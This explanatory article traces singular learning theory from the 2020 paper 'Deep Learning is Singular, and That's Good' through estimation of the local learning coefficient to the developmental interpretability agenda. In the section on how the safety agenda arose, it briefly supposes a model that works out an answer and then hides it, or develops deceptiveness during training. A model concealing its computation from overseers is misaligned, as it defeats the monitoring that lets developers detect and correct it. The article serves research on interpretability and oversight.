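# From "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" to Developmental Interpretability

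## What the 2020 paper argued and measured

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over more than two decades. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads weight over all possible parameter settings, and then shifts weight towards the settings that fit the data. The result is called the posterior. SLT describes how the posterior behaves when many settings give exactly the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. In the 2020s a group in Melbourne applied SLT to deep learning. Their work led to an AI safety research agenda called developmental interpretability, in which researchers try to understand a network by following how its structure forms during training.

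The Melbourne work began with *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a short paper posted that October that offered "an invitation to singular learning theory". Six members of the University of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics wrote it: Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei, Mingming Gong, Hui Li, Jesse Gell-Redman and Thomas Quella. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* accepted the journal version, with Wei as first author, in April 2022 (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022). Most of the theorems in both versions come from Watanabe's 2009 textbook and his 2013 paper on model selection. The six added a short proof about a common type of network, a critique of the idea that flat minima explain good generalisation, and two sets of small experiments.

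### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x,w), one for each parameter vector w. Murfet and colleagues follow Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively the distribution responds to small changes in w, is positive definite. In a regular model, any change in w, however small, changes the model's predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

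Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) fail both conditions. A ReLU passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a hidden unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight q contributes q·ReLU(wx + b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing q by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged, so every such unit has a whole curve of parameters that compute the same function. Murfet and colleagues showed that this scaling imposes a fixed linear relation on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The Fisher matrix therefore has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter vector with at least one non-zero hidden weight or bias. The Hessian of the expected loss (its matrix of second derivatives) also has a zero eigenvalue at every such vector that reproduces the true distribution.

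That zero eigenvalue rules out the Laplace approximation, which statisticians often use to estimate how much posterior weight lies around a minimum. The method replaces the loss near the minimum with a quadratic and integrates the resulting Gaussian, which gives a formula with the determinant of the Hessian in a denominator. For a ReLU network, that determinant is zero at every true parameter of this kind, so the formula divides by zero. The minimum is shaped like a valley, and the quadratic terms carry no information about the valley floor or the places where several valleys meet.

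If scaling were the only source of degeneracy, one could remove a parameter per hidden unit and return to regular statistics, leaving little reason to use SLT. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Murfet told Filan that such generic symmetries were the boring kind. He was more interested in how the degree of degeneracy can vary across parameter space, which forces a Bayesian learner to trade accuracy against degeneracy.

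### The learning coefficient

SLT measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient λ, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model at w, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with w instead of the true distribution. K is zero exactly at the true parameters. Let V(t) be the prior weight of all parameters with K(w) < t. As t goes to zero, V(t) shrinks in proportion to t^λ, up to a possible logarithmic factor. When λ is small, nearly correct parameters stay relatively plentiful as t shrinks. The formal definition, which is equivalent, takes −λ to be the largest pole of the function ζ(z) = ∫K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior.

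In the simplest case, K near a true parameter is a sum of squares, c₁w₁² + … + c_d′w_d′², with d′ squares in a model of d parameters. Then K < t confines each of those d′ coordinates to a range proportional to √t and leaves the others free, so the volume is proportional to t^(d′/2) and λ = d′/2. With ten parameters and eight squares, λ is 4. A regular model has d′ = d, so λ = d/2. Watanabe proved that λ never exceeds d/2 if the model can represent the true distribution.

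Other shapes of K give other values of λ. If a single parameter enters as K = w⁴, the condition K < t means |w| < t^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Watanabe (2024) describes the general method in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. The method, which rests on a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, changes coordinates until K becomes a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the prior, with the Jacobian of the change, behaves like a product of powers u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), but such coordinates are hard to find for a real network.

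The paper's critique of flat minima also rests on this volume argument. Deep learning researchers had long associated good generalisation with low curvature, measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In the sum-of-squares case, the volume is proportional to t^(d′/2)/√(c₁⋯c_d′). Curvature affects only the constant factor, while the number of curved directions, d′, sets the exponent, which has the larger effect on volume when t is small enough. Comparing curvatures therefore makes sense in a regular model, where every minimum has the same exponent, but not in a singular model, where the exponents can differ.

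### From λ to model selection and prediction error

One of Watanabe's theorems uses λ to choose between models. The classical Bayesian information criterion scores a model by nL + (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points, L is the average loss at the best fit, and d is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better, so the criterion almost never favors a large neural network, because d is enormous. But its derivation uses the Laplace approximation, which is valid only for regular models. Watanabe's version, nL + λ log n, is valid for both regular and singular models. For 21 parameters and 1,000 data points, the classical penalty (d/2) log n is about 73. If λ were 8 instead of 10.5, the penalty would be about 55.

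The other theorem is that the Bayesian generalisation error, averaged over datasets, is λ/n plus smaller terms. It follows from the first result in a line or two. The free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the dataset, grows on average like nS + λ log n, where S is the entropy of the true distribution. The expected error on the next data point is the average increase in free energy from n to n + 1 data points, minus S. This leaves the increase in λ log n, which is about λ/n.

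This holds for the Bayes predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all parameters under the posterior. Practitioners normally use one trained parameter, either the maximum likelihood estimate or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which also takes the prior into account. The error of these estimates is C/n for a different constant C. In regular models C and λ both equal d/2, so the choice between averaging and a single parameter hardly matters for large n. In singular models C is generally larger than λ, so averaging should predict better than any single parameter.

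### Sampling the last layers

Exact Bayesian averaging is infeasible for a whole network, so Murfet and colleagues tried Bayesian averaging over only the final layers of small networks. Each network had three inputs, one or five hidden layers of five ReLU units, then two 3×3 weight matrices, with or without a ReLU between them, leading to three outputs. The true function was a randomly initialised network of the same shape. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze the early layers, and drew posterior samples for the last matrix alone or for the last two (18 parameters) with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. They compared the results with the trained network itself and the Laplace approximation. For each method, they measured error on 10,000 test points over 30 datasets of each size n and fitted a line to the error against 1/n. The slope of this line is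 the method's empirical learning coefficient, and a lower value is better.

| Early hidden layers | Activation between last two matrices | Sampling, last two | Sampling, last only | MAP | Laplace, last only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 | 2,155 |
| 5 | none | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 2,039 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 | 1,121 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1,416 |

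The Laplace approximation over the last two matrices gave an infinite slope in all four settings because the degenerate Hessian made the calculation unstable. Sampling beat the MAP estimate every time, though only slightly with five early layers and no activation. The margin widened with minibatch training. With one early layer and a ReLU, last-layer sampling scored 10.7, compared with 35.6 for MAP. The team also tried targets outside the model class and saw the same ordering in most settings, but the deeper networks fit those targets poorly. The 2020 version also prints identical figures for full-batch and minibatch training, so one of the two tables is presumably a copying error.

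The last column of the table is odd. The output is linear in the final matrix, and the noise and prior are Gaussian, so the posterior over that matrix is exactly Gaussian. A Laplace approximation at its peak should therefore agree with sampling. Murfet and colleagues expected it to be sound there, yet it came out hundreds of times worse. Neither version of the paper explains the gap, and singularity cannot be the cause in a regular model. A computational error seems more likely. The experiment does support averaging over the posterior rather than using a point estimate, at least in very small networks. It provides little evidence about how badly Laplace performs where it is valid, and it did not test the λ/n law. As far as Wei and colleagues knew, others had checked that law only in reduced rank regression, a linear model with a bottleneck.

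### A learning coefficient that came out too small

The other experiment tested the prediction that a simpler true distribution lowers λ by leaving more of the network unused. In a regular model, λ depends only on the number of parameters, but in a singular model it also depends on the true distribution.

Murfet and colleagues used a network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. The targets were networks with three, four or five active units, arranged symmetrically around the centre of a square so that each unit adds a fold to the function. The method for estimating λ comes from Watanabe's 2013 paper. It raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, and samples from the resulting posterior. The expected total loss is approximately a constant plus λ/β. The team ran the No-U-Turn sampler at five values of β, kept 20,000 samples each time, and regressed the average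 loss on 1/β to estimate λ from the slope. Watanabe had used two temperatures, and the journal version of the 2020 paper presents the extra three as a simple improvement.

The estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 for three, four and five units. The theory requires the expected loss to be analytic, which it is not for a ReLU network, so Wei and colleagues repeated the test with a smooth approximation to the ReLU and got 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556. The estimates increase with the number of units, as predicted, but the total increase is about 0.03, and the reported standard deviation for three units is 0.027. They also note that each estimate is an average over only three training sets.

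The size of the estimates is a worse problem than their noise. Neither version of the paper compares them with a lower bound, although an elementary one is available. The graph of the target with five active units has five creases, the straight lines along which the units switch on. A network with five hidden units can reproduce this graph only by placing one unit on each crease. If the incoming weights and biases are held fixed near such a solution, and only the output bias and the five output weights vary, the network's output is linear in these six numbers, so K is a quadratic polynomial in them. The six numbers multiply a constant function and five ReLUs with different creases. These functions are linearly independent, because no combination of the others can cancel a crease that only one of them has. K therefore curves upwards in all six directions, and the region where K < t has, in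 those directions, a volume of at most a constant times t³. This means λ is at least 3, whatever the other fifteen parameters do, but the estimate was 0.555.

Extending the count to the incoming weights gives the exact value of λ. Each active unit has four parameters, but the scaling symmetry removes one, leaving three independent directions. The output bias adds one more in total. Spare units add none, because they can be inactive over the whole square. A target with m active units therefore has 3m + 1 curved directions, and λ = (3m + 1)/2, which is 5, 6.5 and 8 for the three targets. The argument uses only volumes, so it holds even though the ReLU is not smooth.

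λ does rise with the complexity of the target, as predicted, but the measurement did not verify this. The true increase is 1.5 per unit, rather than 0.015. Murfet and colleagues derived that λ would be 8 if K were quadratic across the set of true parameters. Their estimate was more than ten times smaller, so they concluded that K is not quadratic there. For the five-unit target, K is quadratic there and the scaling symmetry accounts for every flat direction, so 8 was the correct value. The journal version repeats that the estimate is more than an order of magnitude below 8, so its figure is also under 0.8.

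One can only guess why the estimator failed. All the results lie near 0.5, the slope that a single curved direction would produce. The inverse temperatures were centred on 1/log(20,000), or roughly 0.1, so the data counted for about a tenth of their normal weight. (The 20,000 is the number of posterior samples; each training set had 1,000 points.) The prior also allowed weights on the order of 50. The sampler may therefore have spent its time among networks whose hidden units were all switched off, leaving only the output bias to be fitted. The close straight-line fits, with R² of about 0.98 or higher, would not reveal this, because the wrong region of parameter space also gives a straight line.

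### Skalse's objection

The paper closed by arguing that singularities are "necessary for neural networks with large numbers of parameters to have low generalisation error". By 2023 some readers in the AI safety community had taken SLT to explain why networks generalise. Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it does not. A network can usually fit its training data with many functions, most of which would do badly on new data, and the puzzle is why training finds a good one. Watanabe's theorems imply a preference for regions with low λ, but they do not guarantee that low λ goes with functions that are simple in a sense relevant to the real world.

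Skalse's example was a machine that uses 15 parameters to learn fourth-degree polynomials, where the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more parameters. Skalse argued that it would prefer x⁴ to simpler curves through the same point. The example does not quite work, because if the data determine all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 to λ whatever its value, so λ is 5/2 for every one of these curves. The general claim still holds, because a machine with the stated defect is easy to build. One example is the model (1 + u³)x⁴, with one parameter u. If the true function is x⁴, K grows like u⁶ and λ is 1/6. If it is the zero function, at u = −1, λ is 1/2, so x⁴ is the simpler of the two by this measure.

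Murfet replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, given that the classical criterion penalises every parameter. Murfet thought SLT comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about whether large-n formulas apply in practice and whether training resembles Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet conceded that SLT gave no deep reason for this, and accepted in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that some expository writing had let readers think otherwise. Murfet now saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

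The exchange leaves the 2020 theory intact but narrows its use. SLT accounts for the architecture through λ, which depends on how the network maps parameters to functions. But it takes the architecture as given, so researchers still have to show that real networks have low λ on real tasks. The paper's only step toward showing this was the experiment with folded targets.

Even the first half of the puzzle has rival answers. The position paper *Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that older frameworks, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, already explain the success of overparameterized models. Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that SLT's approximations, though exact in the limit of infinite data, can be very far off in high dimensions with any realistic amount of data.

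### Three problems left open

Murfet and colleagues ended by listing the gaps between SLT and deep learning in practice. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of data, rather than by sampling from a posterior. Some earlier work had suggested that noise makes SGD behave like a sampler whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Murfet and colleagues cited that work as a possible link but did not test it.

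They also had no way to obtain λ for a large network. Mathematicians had worked out exact values for a few small models, with considerable effort, and the sampler used in the experiments does not scale to large networks. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, still described a broadly applicable method of calculation as elusive. Murfet and colleagues proposed the known small cases as standard benchmarks for methods that claim to approximate a network's posterior. They also suggested that model selection might need only the right ranking of models, not exact values of λ. Later work turned to a local version of λ, measured around one trained parameter.

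The remaining problem is that the standard theorems assume realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, and no network does this for human text. Watanabe had extended the theory to some unrealisable cases, under an additional condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. Murfet and colleagues suggested that the power laws by which language models improve with scale might be a sign of new phenomena in the unrealisable case.

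## How the learning coefficient became measurable in large networks

In 2020 Murfet and colleagues knew of no way to estimate the learning coefficient λ in a network of modern size. Murfet later told Filan about being "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would manage it for a model with a hundred million parameters. The coefficient depends on the posterior, and Murfet doubts that anyone will ever sample accurately from the posterior of a large network. Susan Wei and Murfet's PhD student Edmund Lau nevertheless tried a crude sampler that took little compute. It worked better than Murfet expected, perhaps because λ depends on coarse features of the posterior that even a poor sampler can capture.

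In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Murfet and Wei turned this attempt into a general method, which they revised and tested at larger scale in 2024. Furman and Wang worked at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI safety.

### A coefficient for one trained network

Watanabe's λ is a property of a whole model and the distribution it is learning. Lau and colleagues describe a single trained network by restricting the volume calculation to nearby parameters. Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L, and draw a small ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), is the exponent at which the volume V(ε) of parameters in the ball with loss below L(w*) + ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. The definition does not require w* to reproduce the true distribution.

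Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1, the regular value d/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, they form a cross along the two axes, whose area shrinks like ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 divides the disc's area by 16 but only halves the area of the cross. In information terms, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when one halves an already small tolerance.

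### Building the estimator

Measuring such a volume directly is infeasible in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues use the free energy instead. The ball's unnormalised posterior weight is the integral over the ball of exp(−nLₙ(w)) times the prior, where Lₙ is the average loss on n data points. The free energy is the negative logarithm of that integral, and to leading order it equals nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Subtracting nLₙ(w*) and dividing by log n would give the LLC if the integral could be computed.

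Two substitutions make the calculation practical. Lau and colleagues replace the hard edge of the ball with a Gaussian factor, exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2), which pulls samples back towards the trained parameter. They then use a result from Watanabe's 2013 paper. If one raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, the average total loss under the resulting posterior matches the free energy to leading order. The estimator becomes

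λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

With n = 10,000, log n is about 9.21 and nβ is about 1,086. If the samples' average loss is 0.01 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimate is about 10.9.

The volume law explains why the exponent λ can be estimated from a rise in loss. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβt), and the average of t under the resulting distribution is exactly λ/(nβ). Around a degenerate minimum, the sampler can move far with little rise in loss. The argument assumes that the samples stay where the volume law holds and that the loss confines them more than the Gaussian pull does.

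The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A conventional sampler needs the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for modern datasets, so SGLD estimates the gradient from a small batch. Each step moves the weights down that gradient, scaled by nβ, pulls them towards w* with strength γ, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the formula uses the average of the batch losses computed along the way. However, the samples are no longer formally guaranteed to follow the intended distribution.

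The 2020 experiment also relied on Watanabe's 2013 paper, but it sampled from the whole parameter space and used full-dataset gradients. Lau and colleagues sample near one parameter, w*, and need one temperature instead of five because they know the loss at w* and can subtract it. The Gaussian pull also guards against the drift that probably spoiled the 2020 estimates.

### Tests with known answers

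There was little evidence that the 2023 version of the method was accurate. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that it had recovered true values only for toy models with two parameters. For networks of about two million parameters, the only evidence was that repeated runs agreed.

Furman and Lau first tested whether minibatches distort the estimate. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 points. SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a standard sampler with full-dataset gradients, and needed far less computation on the larger datasets. This indicates that minibatches did not distort the estimates, but both samplers took equally small steps, so they could have missed the same parts of the landscape.

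Testing whether an estimate of λ is accurate requires a network whose λ is known. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no activation function in between, are the largest models for which exact values exist. They can compute only linear functions, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so they are highly degenerate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula for a simple case. Two 10×10 matrices whose product should be zero have 200 parameters and a λ of 37.5, whereas a regular model with 200 parameters would have a λ of 100. Miki Aoyagi worked out the values for any number of layers in 2024.

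Furman and Lau generated deep linear networks of many shapes, with up to 100 million parameters, and estimated the LLC at a known perfect solution of each. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues found the same accuracy at solutions reached by SGD. The comparison is slightly inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, while the experiments measured one solution at a time. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but could not be certain.

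Furman and Lau also tested the estimate under the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, which lets one make a minimum look sharper or flatter without changing the function. The true LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Rescaling could still change the estimate, because SGLD adds equal noise to every weight, but they found that the estimate stayed the same once they adjusted the step size for each direction.

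### Image classifiers and language models

Lau and colleagues next trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, varying one training setting at a time. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. Penalising large weights also lowered the LLC. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish these networks. The results fit the idea that such settings lead training towards simpler solutions. They are weaker evidence about degeneracy in particular, because the estimate also responds to ordinary curvature, which researchers have long associated with good generalisation.

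Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18 or of language models. Murfet told Filan that researchers had "basically no idea" whether the estimates for language models were accurate, and that the absolute values were most likely wrong. Murfet put more trust in changes in the estimates. In deep linear networks, the estimate jumps during training when the theory predicts a change in geometry, and in small language models it shifts when other evidence points to a change in internal structure. Lau and colleagues likewise recommend comparing models that differ in only one respect. Relying on differences works if the error stays roughly constant, but if the error grows with the weights during training, it could create a false trend in the estimates.

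A single number for a whole language model also combines everything the model is learning, so Murfet's group began to freeze all the weights except those of one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. They treat the free weights as a smaller model with its own posterior, and SGLD perturbs only those weights. They can also compute the loss on chosen data, such as computer code, to find how tightly that data constrains the component. Kurumadani credits George Wang and colleagues with introducing these refined LLCs, which they used to follow how attention heads specialise during training.

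### Billions of parameters

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the estimates to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It covers models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and one estimate for the largest took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 graphics processor. The paper uses compression experiments as a sanity check in place of a comparison with exact values. The LLC counts the bits needed to specify a solution, so it should be related to how far one can compress the network.

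The sampler settings put these estimates far from the limit in which theory defines the LLC. The experiments fixed nβ at 30, which under the rule β = 1/log n would suit a dataset of about 150 examples. With the loss averaged over tokens, an estimate of 30 would mean that the typical sample has a loss 1 higher than the trained model's, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to 37% of the trained model's. The step size also fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3×10⁻⁶ for the largest, whose chains ran for only 100 steps. If the chains followed the plain update described above, an unconstrained weight in the largest model would have spread to only about 30% of the width that the Gaussian pull allows, while one in the smallest model would have reached the full width within about ten steps. Differences between model sizes may therefore partly reflect the sampler, but comparisons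 between checkpoints of one model at least use the same settings.

By 2026 researchers had also applied the LLC and related measurements to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to score another model's answers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, object that nobody had compared estimates at this scale with a mechanism identified by other means. They made this comparison for Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. They assigned roles to 26 of the network's 144 components (attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them) by removing or altering parts of the network and observing its predictions. They then measured the geometry around all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

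SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the Gaussian factor's pull toward that solution enough to preserve the predictions, the factor almost entirely determined the result. They therefore drew small random displacements and kept to a region where the predictions barely changed.

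Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one representative temperature, the first correction beyond the quadratic changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%. The estimate was therefore a soft count of curved directions, with each direction contributing up to 1/2 if its curvature exceeded a threshold set by the temperature. Lowering the threshold kept raising the count, because the curvatures had no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. Ji and colleagues found no plateau that would give a single value of λ.

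The comparison with the bracket mechanism gave mixed results. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median partial rank correlation 0.51). But when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the association was a trend shared by the whole network. The count of curved directions was more specific to individual components. Its correlation with changes in their effects was 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. At the end of training, LLC estimates and removal effects ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

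Anyone who uses such measurements to track how a capability forms therefore has to subtract the model-wide trend first. Oddly, the far-ranging SGLD estimate correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, a change that the careful local measurements did not detect.

### Singularities or something broader

The missing plateau bears on a dispute about what λ̂ measures. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the estimator measures the volume of good solutions around a trained network, which governs Bayesian generalisation. But it objects to reading the estimate as a property of a singularity. Singularities control the volume only in the limit of infinite data, and the post argues that realistic datasets are nowhere near that limit.

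The post's example is a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and 256 weights that has to learn the constant function zero. The post expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which oscillate more as their degree increases. The expansion's coefficients shrink so quickly that only about (log n)² of them are detectable from n data points. The measured learning coefficient should therefore grow like (log n)² and reach the true λ, which the post put at 64, only with an astronomical amount of data. A sampling experiment showed the predicted growth, although the post cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

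The figure of 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD candidate working on SLT at the University of Melbourne, replied that the true λ is far lower. Watanabe wrote in with the same correction, and *Learning zero* conceded the point.

Kurumadani's new upper bounds make it possible to work out the right value, at least for inputs from a bounded range. The formula starts with 128, one for each hidden unit's input weight, and subtracts the exponents of x in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) in order. The first eleven exponents add up to 121, and the remaining 7 counts as 7/23 of the twelfth. The bound on λ is half the total count of 11 + 7/23, or about 5.65. For networks with one input, the bound agrees with Aoyagi's exact results. With more inputs it can be too high, and for the two 10×10 matrices above it gives 50 instead of 37.5.

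The correction weakens the example considerably. If the measured value grows like (log n)², lowering the target from 64 to 5.65 divides the required log n by about 3.4, so a requirement of 10³⁰ data points would shrink to about 10⁹. The post's author maintained that the main argument still holds because the data required still grows very quickly with network width. Gerraty answered that this depends on λ growing with width. In a two-layer linear network followed by a softmax, which converts outputs into probabilities, λ stops growing once the network is wide enough, and Gerraty expected something similar for ReLU networks. The author agreed that λ is much lower in the linear case.

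The post also exempts some models from its objection, including linear models on highly symmetric tasks and models with only about 20 parameters. The success with deep linear networks is therefore weak evidence that the geometric reading holds for transformers, because even the critics find that reading most plausible for linear models. Vaintrob gives a nonlinear counterexample in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. For networks that learn modular addition, a calculation from statistical physics predicts the free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading constant is an integral over the distribution of the neurons' weights and is not a rational number, so it cannot be λ, which must be rational. Vaintrob prefers to call the measured quantity a heat capacity, the physicists' term for how average energy responds to temperature.

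Ji and colleagues' measurements support this broader reading for Pythia-1B, at least over the temperatures they examined. Their count of curved directions grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the inverse temperature over the upper part of the range, so a hundredfold change in temperature changes the count about sixteenfold. Interpreting an LLC estimate for such a model therefore requires knowing the temperature at which it was taken.

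## Phase transitions in training and the safety agenda built on them

SLT also predicts that a Bayesian learner in a singular model will sometimes switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates. This follows from the free energy formula, nL + λ log n, because the posterior favours the region where this sum is lowest. The loss term, nL, grows faster with n than the complexity term, λ log n, so the posterior can shift from a simple region to a more complex but more accurate one.

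Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 15. B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, near n = 9,100. The posterior shifts sharply from A to B around this point. Leaving out lower-order terms, A is about 19,000 times as probable as B at n = 8,000, but B is about 2,700 times as probable as A at n = 10,000. In a regular model, the posterior instead settles gradually around one parameter.

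Watanabe had described these Bayesian phase transitions in the 2009 textbook. The 2020 paper adopted the λ log n term to compare whole models, and did not propose studying stages of training. In 2021, Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis at Melbourne on phase transitions in neural networks. The push to apply the idea to AI safety came from outside the university.

### How the agenda arose

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet to ask what SLT could say about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Murfet recalled to Filan eventually answering, "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment". SLT was then highly theoretical, with no established connection to how engineers train networks. Murfet reconsidered after reading more about alignment and coming to expect that AI would soon do mathematics cheaply, which made slow work in pure mathematics harder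 to justify. By mid-2023, Murfet had sketched an analogy between the transitions in training and the steps by which an embryo develops.

A summit on SLT and alignment followed that summer, with Watanabe as keynote speaker. In July Jesse Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published the agenda as *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. In *Announcing Timaeus*, posted on 22 October 2023, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced the research organisation they had been planning since June. Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus worked on applying the tools to large models.

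The safety agenda rests on the view that testing a model's outputs cannot establish what it is computing. A model might, for example, work out an answer and then hide it. Researchers would monitor training for structural changes, trace each change to a subset of the weights, and determine how it fits with the existing structures. They would then know when and where to apply other interpretability tools. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or stop the training run.

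The agenda rests on a conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. The proposal acknowledged that physicists define phase transitions for large collections of particles, whereas a single SGD run resembles the path of one particle. It argued that the two kinds of transition are nevertheless related because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both. The plan for the first six months was to run sanity checks, starting with two cases where sudden changes were already known.

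### Polygons in a toy model

The simpler case was the toy model of superposition, a small network introduced in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a version that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is non-zero at a time. The network represents each input as a vector in the plane, and in many solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs and a pentagon only five.

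The model is simple enough to calculate λ by counting. It has twelve weights and six biases, and rotating the whole polygon changes nothing, so the hexagon fixes 17 directions and its λ is half that number, 8.5. The pentagon leaves two more weights and a bias free, which lowers λ to 7, but its loss is 0.0687, compared with 0.0482 for the hexagon. The two leading terms alone would put the switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 450. Chen and colleagues predicted it near 600, and found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the posterior for ten datasets of each size. The difference between 450 and 600 presumably comes from lower-order terms, which Murfet told Filan are significant at this scale.

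Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting one set of runs near a square to make early transitions easier to see. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the solutions they had classified, and the estimated LLC rose at each step, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". A true LLC cannot be negative, but some of the estimates were, so only their order is informative.

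SGD only partly matches the posterior. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition their posterior sampling clearly confirmed. Some runs went from the pentagon to a variant that outputs a constant guess for the ignored input. That variant has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.0618), so to leading order the posterior gives the hexagon more weight at every sample size.

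Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every SGD transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but that SGD may not make every Bayesian transition, because the solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. Their calculations supported the hypothesis for most of the SGD transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two.

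### Stages in a small language model

The other case was in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with these stages.

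| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

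An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If an unusual name appears twice in a text, the head can use the first occurrence to complete the second. It depends on the previous-token heads, and together they form the induction circuit.

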